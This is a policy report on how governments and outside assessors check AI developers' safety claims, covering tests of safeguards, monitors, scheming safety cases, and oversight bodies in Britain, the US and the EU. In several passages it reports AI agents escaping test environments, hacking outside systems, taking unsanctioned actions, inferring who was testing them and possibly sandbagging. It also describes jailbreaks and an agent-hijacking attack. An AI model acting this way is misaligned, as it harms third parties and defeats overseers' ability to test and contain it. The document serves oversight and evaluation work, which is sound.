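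A developer could fairly report that a model usually fails at a dangerous task, even if a user would probably succeed by trying repeatedly. If the model has a 20 per cent chance of completing the task on each try, and the tries are independent, a user who tries ten times and can recognise a correct result has an 89 per cent chance of getting one. A checker therefore needs enough computing time to try repeatedly, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

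Some models are also too capable for the tests to measure precisely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR doesn't give precise estimates above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long, and that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in that range. METR said it could still use its tests to identify a much more capable model. But if a safety claim depends on a model staying below, say, 100 hours, a checker would have to build harder tests before confirming it.

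### Safeguards and rare failures

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls meant to prevent misuse of a model. Suppose a developer claims that at most one in 10,000 attempts to get a harmful answer succeeds. A checker who wants 95 per cent confidence in that claim needs about 30,000 attempts without a harmful answer. The number comes from the formula used for missile firings, here ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999).

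At a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000, those 30,000 attempts would produce three harmful answers on average, and the chance of getting none would be about 5 per cent. If the checker allows one harmful answer, the test needs about 47,000 attempts. The average would then be 4.7, and the chance of getting no more than one would again be about 5 per cent.

A good product is more likely to pass the longer test. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, the product has a 74 per cent chance of passing the shorter test and a 92 per cent chance of passing the longer one.

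Software can make 47,000 attempts fairly cheaply, but a person or an automated grader must then judge the answers. If an automated grader misses half the harmful ones, the checker needs about 60,000 clean attempts instead of 30,000. The attempts must also be independent, like the missile firings. If the checker writes 300 prompts and makes 100 small variations of each, the test may amount to only 300 attempts, enough to support a claim of about one failure in 100.

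Even a flawless test is weak evidence about attackers who adapt. The failure rate applies only to the mix of attempts tested, and attackers can choose a different mix. They keep whatever comes closest to working, change it and try again. If one odd phrasing defeats the safeguards nearly every time but makes up only one in a million attempts in the checker's mix, a test of 30,000 attempts has a 97 per cent chance of missing it. The checker could honestly report that the product met the claim, and somebody could then post the phrasing online, where it would work for nearly everyone who copied it.

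An attacker can also succeed by persisting. Someone who makes 30,000 independent attempts against a product that only just meets the claim has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Account controls can make this much harder. If the developer closes an account after 100 suspicious attempts, the attacker has only about a 1 per cent chance of success with each account, and needs about 300 accounts to reach the same 95 per cent. So the checker should also find out how reliably the developer notices such attempts and how easily a banned user can open another account.

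A more useful test would measure how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards, which is closer to what a government needs to know than an average failure rate. A checker could explain the filters to skilled attackers, pay them for a fixed number of hours and record how long each success took. The result would soon be out of date, because attackers learn new methods and developers change their products.

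### The model's own conduct

Developers also claim that a model won't cause serious harm on its own initiative. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible.

Some of the evidence for such claims comes from monitoring models as they work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks each action before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents that month and found that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases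 a week reach human reviewers.

One block in 47,000 comes to roughly 21,000 blocked decisions in a billion. That number could be low because the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or because the monitor rarely notices when they do. A checker could find out which by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones. If the monitor caught all 300 planted actions, the checker could be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses at most about one in 100 actions of that kind. The result wouldn't cover kinds of misconduct the checker hadn't thought to plant.

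Reviewers have more often assessed a developer's argument than tested its monitors in this way. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented its evidence clearly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, was based only on the company's internal version of its August report and describes the review as "relatively lightweight". Like the scientists who reviewed the 1997 missile-defence test, reviewers in this position can't find evidence that the developer left out.

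A checker can also choose which question to investigate instead of reviewing the developer's claims. METR moved toward this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of its own. According to the safety case, a scheming model could cause such harm only if it both understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled people. If that is right, a model that lacks either ability cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that it did not have what it would need.

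*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review by six people from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London. The reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

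Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed concerns, so that nobody's early opinion would sway the others. The team then made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm and looked for reasons each step of the argument might fail. Finally, it wrote three arguments against relying on the safety case. The reviewers tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it.

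Many of the gaps were in how the claim was defined. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It was also unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and long-term memory that users might give it. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also didn't specify what behaviour would invalidate it, even though it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve.

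Barrett and colleagues also challenged the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to sabotage a company. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing so. The reviewers cited two accidents in which one faulty change got past ordinary controls. In 2024, an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

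The CrowdStrike case is the better counter-example because its estimated cost was at least $2 billion in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Neither case involved deliberate sabotage, but a model that could make a similar change in one step might not need to hide for long. Google DeepMind therefore needed to support the premise with more than a short analogy.

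The reviewers found moderate support in the test results for the claim that Gemini lacked exceptional stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same conclusions about its situational awareness. The safety case also couldn't rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests.

The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said the shortcomings reflected the state of the whole field. They judged the safety case by the standards for deciding whether to deploy a model, though they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had written it for that purpose or as research. Some of what they found missing may exist inside the company.

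The main advice for future reviews is to establish at the start which decision a safety case supports, what system it covers and where people will use that system. Reviewers should identify the main dangers and the weakest parts of the argument before they read the developer's assessment. Developers should disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

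The team also tried formally weighing each piece of evidence by judging how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The two members who did this found that the exercise helped their own thinking but that the results were not directly useful. With closer contact, the team could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information. Instead, it spent part of its four person-months reconstructing that information.

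### What behavioural tests can't settle

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't check some claims, however well the tests are designed. A model that hides an aim during testing can produce exactly the same results as a model that never had the aim.

Suppose a checker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim. If the tests would expose such an aim half the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. But if a model with the aim would always recognise the tests and behave well, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many clean results there are.

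This creates a problem for laws that require evidence about hidden aims or loss of control. Seth and Sankarapu compared seven sets of AI rules and principles, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53, with the access that outside evaluators could routinely get. Each of the seven included at least one claim that could not be checked with that access. The comparison depends partly on their judgement of how much access each claim needs.

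They also want checkers to examine a model's internal workings. One method is a probe, a simple program trained to recognise patterns inside the model that accompany deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In another, teams searched for a model's hidden aims, and those with tools for examining its internals did much better than a team without access to the data.

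If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe this accurate would still raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer it caught. Researchers have to develop a probe on kinds of deception they already know about, so it may miss others. Seth and Sankarapu themselves think such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter alone.

The best reply to their argument is that governments usually need to know only that the chance of serious harm is low enough, and a model may be unable to do much harm even if it has bad aims. A checker can instruct a model to misbehave and see whether the monitors catch it, or test whether it is capable of evading them. Google DeepMind's safety case took the second approach, which doesn't require proof of the model's aims.

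This is a good argument for limiting what a model may do and testing those limits. It is strongest for weaker models, because a model that can convincingly fake incompetence in a stealth test is already fairly stealthy. The argument becomes less reassuring as models improve. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's office for testing advanced AI, reported that models were becoming harder to monitor. For the most capable models, a checker would therefore do better to combine behavioural tests with internal evidence and checks on the monitors than to rely on good test results alone.

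### Security and promised procedures

Security claims are as much about a company's staff and computers as about its models. A developer may claim that a model under test can't reach outside systems, or that nobody has stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none happened, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place.

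A checker could hire people to try to steal the weights, and could give a capable model a reason and an opportunity to leave its test environment. If every attempt failed, the checker would know that the defences had withstood that much skill and time, though a hostile government might have more of both. Checking security also creates a risk, because a thief could target any outsider who has access to the company's network. Checkers would need secure premises and vetted staff, as they do when they check secret weapons.

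A promise to follow a procedure is easier to check, as long as the company kept records. If a developer promised to finish its tests before releasing a model, the checker needs to see when the tests ended, who approved the release and which version the testers had. If the developer trained the model further or gave it new tools after the tests, the checker could miss an important change, as the FAA's certification engineers did with MCAS.

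Published documents may leave even basic questions unanswered. For example, Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini. Proof that a developer followed the procedure it promised also doesn't show that the model is safe, because the procedure may be weak.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The claim that AI is not yet speeding up research past some threshold is about a whole company. It matters because AI that helps build its successors could bring dangerous abilities before the developer or a government is prepared for them. Nearly all the evidence is inside the company, including the test scores of models it never released.

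Staff surveys are a poor source of evidence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. People also find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

Even an accurate answer about personal productivity wouldn't show how much AI speeds up a whole project. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If half the time on a project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half goes on waiting for training runs, the whole project would go less than twice as fast.

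Anthropic also measures how much of its research work AI does. Business Today reports that Claude could lead 26 per cent of the measured work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. The increase is evidence of rapid change, but it measures how work is divided between people and AI, not the speed of progress.

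Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It examined the scores of unreleased models, records of training and computing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff members. It did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

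Part of the evidence was an index that combines many test results. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

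METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed roughly that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase by October. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and no one can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

The wording of a threshold can decide whether a company has crossed it. If a company's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one. The company would have met a threshold of two for its overall pace, but not for AI's contribution, which is a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). A government would need to decide which of these it means before asking anyone to check.

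METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered this more likely too high than too low but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two the company thought the factor might be.

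METR judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. As with Canada's F-35 purchase, the most useful evidence was in unpublished internal figures.

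The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". Faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger that METR was investigating. But, as with Golden Dome's design, this is a stronger reason to keep the details from the public than from a second group of checkers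 who would also keep them secret.

A second group could be valuable because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it learned more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Members could then see the full report of about 100 pages and have their own analysts test its conclusions.

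## Who checks AI developers today

In late 2026, the outside bodies with the most experience of testing AI models have little power to demand evidence from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff but sees unreleased models only if the developers agree. The European Union has had enforcement powers since August but is still building its capacity to test. The American testing centre also relies on voluntary agreements, and it stopped publishing its results in June. A few private assessors also work inside the companies, on terms the companies have accepted.

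| Checker | How it gets access | Its own tests | What it can do about a bad result | Who can keep findings from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Voluntary agreements | More than 30 models | Tell the developer and ministers | The British government |
| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary agreements with five developers | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Tell the developer and other officials | The US administration |
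| National Security Agency (US) | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Classified tests of hacking ability | Designate the model for early government access | The US administration |
| AI Office (EU) | Legal powers since August 2026 | Funding for testing capacity due by 2027 | Investigate and fine the developer | The European Commission |
| Embedded assessors | Agreement with the company | Depends on the agreed scope | Publish a report | The company, for confidential material |

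### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in 2023. In July 2026 it announced that it would move responsibility for the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister, according to its *machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

AISI can't require a developer to hand over a model, but some developers have given it far more than a customer would see. In May 2025, AISI began testing the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping people make biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of models with some guardrails removed, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so the testers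 could attack one layer at a time, and it stopped banning their accounts.

The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards on many different harmful requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The two sides met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of faults. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. One set of faults had let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system.

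By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them. This result is more useful than a simple pass because it gives some idea of how much work an attack would take. But the account comes from OpenAI and mentions no fault that the company decided to leave unfixed, so it can't show how often OpenAI rejects AISI's advice.

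Later tests suggest that fixing one product's faults doesn't make the next one secure. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, reports that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its testers sent one chatbot thousands of automated prompts and got it to give instructions for making anthrax. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

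Developers act on many of AISI's findings. In a written answer to Parliament in March, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with a large number of faults before release (Narayan, 2026). These changes improved products the companies already planned to release, but AISI could not stop a release if a developer ignored a serious finding.

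The science department's annual report, DSIT (2026), says that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has over 100 technical staff. AISI also employs policy and operations staff, so its total headcount is probably higher than the roughly 100 employees The New York Times reported. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much of its research, including some that is awkward for it. In April 2026 it described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. A model that can work out who is testing it may behave better during the test than it would elsewhere.

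Testing can cause harm too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an AISI report from July that recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. AISI deserves some credit for publishing the number. But a government that wants more testing of dangerous abilities will need to pay for better containment, both at its own testing offices and at the companies.

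### A model that AISI could not test

In April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

By September this arrangement was in doubt. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing such models with partners. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying only a set of US organisations had it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined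 to submit a model.

AISI had kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't name them all. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that he attributed the renewed access to conversations with the US government and said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

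The American request is understandable if a model can find flaws in government computers that officials have not yet fixed. But it means a foreign government can delay AISI's tests until the developer has little time to act on the results, even though AISI has skilled staff and good relations with the companies.

### The American testing centre

The US testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

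One of CAISI's best-documented tests was of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and programs on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access and attacked the released version in July 2025. Its team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read.

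The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. OpenAI's own tests had missed this way around its protections. A checker who tried each flaw separately would probably have missed it too.

CAISI has also published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI didn't need the developers' permission to test them. Such assessments should be directly comparable with the developers' own scores, but CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

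Scores depend heavily on the test method. A developer that allowed five tries at each problem could honestly report a much higher score than CAISI would get by allowing one. Outsiders also have good reason to want to repeat CAISI's tests, because it works for a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. They could do so with these models if they knew the method.

Outsiders have had even less information since June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In May the Commerce Department had already removed, without explanation, a description of the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

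Transformer also found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several faults that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because the companies write these documents, and CAISI may have reported faults that the companies left out or that officials kept secret.

There is better evidence that CAISI had little influence on a major decision. In June the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests mattered little. No law requires officials or companies to act on CAISI's findings.

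### The missing director and the move towards the White House

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns after four days in the job. It acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been interim. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency, then became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

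Few people know how to test these models, and many of them have worked for the companies that make them. AISI's technical leaders include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. A government can reasonably worry that a former employee will go easy on an old employer, but keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic would have dealt with much of the conflict of interest. Burns's removal may have had as much to do with the administration's dispute with Anthropic at the time.

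In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to CNA, they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

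Supporters argue that the change could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit, since a small unit in a standards agency had little say over Mythos. Officials who work beside the president's advisers might at least present their results before a decision. AISI's chief technology officer is the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and Transformer reports that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI. The Pentagon analysts who tracked the A-12 aircraft likewise got more attention after they moved under the acquisition chief.

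Critics fear that the White House could soften or withhold findings that the industry dislikes. The A-12 case also supports them, because the acquisition chief decided how strongly to put the analysts' warning to the Secretary of Defense. A checker can work closely with political leaders and remain credible if it publishes its findings and has some protection against dismissal. AISI at least still publishes its findings, but CAISSI doesn't, and no statute sets out CAISSI's duties or requires the president to explain the removal of its director. The public would probably never know if the White House changed one of CAISSI's findings.

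### How much Britain and the United States spend

Press reports disagree about how much more funding Britain's AISI has than its US counterpart, CAISI. ABC News reports that AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding.

The difference comes mainly from the American figure. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million into $161 million, and at that rate AISI's £66 million a year is about $89 million. That is 8.9 times CAISI's annual appropriation of $10 million, so "one-ninth" would be slightly closer than "one-eighth". But CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years. Adding half of it brings CAISI's 2026 funding to $15 million and lowers the ratio to 5.9, which is the fairer comparison for that year,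 although the loan is temporary.

Some reports make the gap look much larger by comparing several years of British funding with one year of American funding. The New York Times gives AISI's total backing as £360 million, or about $480 million, and CAISI's funding for the year as about $10 million, which produces a misleading ratio of 48. Mint's *AI oversight* mentions both AISI's annual budget and £240 million it received in 2025. That sum would last between three and four years at £66 million a year, so adding it to the annual budget would overstate AISI's yearly funding.

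The gap is likely to grow. HM Treasury promised AISI another £120 million in October, but didn't say over what period (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the government spread it over three years, AISI would have about £106 million a year, roughly 14 times CAISSI's appropriation. The British budget also included £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

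AISI and CAISI differ less in staff than in money. AISI has a little more than three times as many people as CAISI, according to Transformer. AISI's spending includes research grants, but its £66 million budget doesn't reflect its priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion.

### Classified tests under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump gave the intelligence agencies part of the job of testing AI models. Executive Order 14409 set up classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of advanced models. A model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

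The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the agency would judge every model by the same faulty benchmark.

Officials have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed list of attacks could help criminals, and a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them. Neither reason requires one agency to do both jobs. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems to collect intelligence, so it is a potential user of the abilities it measures. Its hacking work gives it expertise, but also an interest in what happens to a model that is very good at hacking.

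The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors, and government agencies to make the final decision. The centres already have secure premises and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. This would add a technical check, but an imperfect one, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and one of the suggested centres belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Defense Secretary ended that institute's work for DOT&E in 2025.

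The order's benchmarks measure only hacking ability, so they can't settle claims about biological weapons or a model's own conduct. For these wider risks, Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

### The European Union's AI Office

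The European Commission oversees advanced models through its AI Office. In May 2026 the Commission still depended on developers' goodwill for access to these models. OpenAI had offered access to a model specialised in cybersecurity, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on Mythos, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*. AISI had tested Mythos a month earlier, although it had no more legal power over Anthropic than the Commission did. AISI's technical reputation probably mattered more to developers than the prospect of future regulation.

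The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect in August. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first major test of these powers concerns AI agents that got out of control during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A testing partner had misconfigured its environment and given the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

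In October the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. It had sent each company two requests by late November and received the replies on 24 November. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

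The companies may have a legal defence. Some lawyers say the Act applies only to models already on the market, and it exempts some research. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. Even if the official is right, the Commission could punish a company after an escape but not enforce good containment beforehand.

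The AI Office can also take advice from a panel of independent scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The panel's questions can expose weak answers, but they can't replace testing. Schwab and colleagues report that the Commission has committed to funding an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. So far its inquiry rests mainly on the two companies' disclosures and written replies.

The maximum fine is large, but how well it deters breaches depends on how likely they are to be detected. If the Commission had an even chance of discovering a breach, a company that cared only about money would still gain from any breach worth more than 1.5 per cent of its yearly sales. A smaller fine would lower that threshold, while a ban on sales could raise it a great deal. Better testing would help deter breaches by making them more likely to be detected.

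### Assessors inside the companies

Some of the closest checking now happens under private agreements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

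OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which looks for deceptive behaviour in models) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

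These assessors can see evidence that a government tester with only a copy of the model would miss, such as internal records and the views of staff. Anthropic let METR publish its unwelcome November findings on the pace of research, which is a good sign, but because of redactions, readers could not check most of METR's reasoning.

Delaying publication of a finding could matter more than redacting it. If an assessor finds a serious fault a week before a release and agrees to publish a month later, nobody outside the company can use the finding to argue against the release. The company will have heard the warning, but it also has the most to gain from going ahead.

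Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners work for a regulator and have a legal right to be there, as do the nuclear inspectors stationed at American reactors. The AI assessors have access because the companies invited them, and a company could presumably narrow an agreement or decline to renew it. In Gujarat, auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported what the plants wanted. An AI assessor may care much more about its reputation than those auditors did, but it still has to consider whether it will lose access if its report is harsh.

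### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Other governments rely even more heavily on AI developers and users to check themselves. Schwab and colleagues examined rules, guidance, strategies and draft laws in twenty "middle powers", which are jurisdictions that matter in AI governance but have no frontier AI developer. The twenty include Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, France and Germany, with the EU as a separate entry.

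Researchers found 136 provisions on testing AI or verifying claims about it in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Ninety of the provisions (66 per cent) involve self-assessment, while 30 (22 per cent) allow assessment by an independent third party. Some offer a choice between the two. Another 30 assign assessment to a national authority.

Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, although elsewhere the paper counts only the EU's as a binding evaluation requirement for developers. Most of the other 130 are guidance, strategies or bills that have not passed. Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore are among the countries that have set up or planned bodies to evaluate AI before requiring anyone to submit to evaluation.

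Safety testing is the most common requirement, with 21 provisions, but the great majority of instruments don't specify a threshold or a condition for failure. When a government requires a safety test without defining a pass, whoever runs the test decides what counts as passing, and that is usually the company. Only two provisions call for human uplift testing, which measures how much more a person can do with a model than without it, though this is often what a government most needs to know about a dangerous ability.

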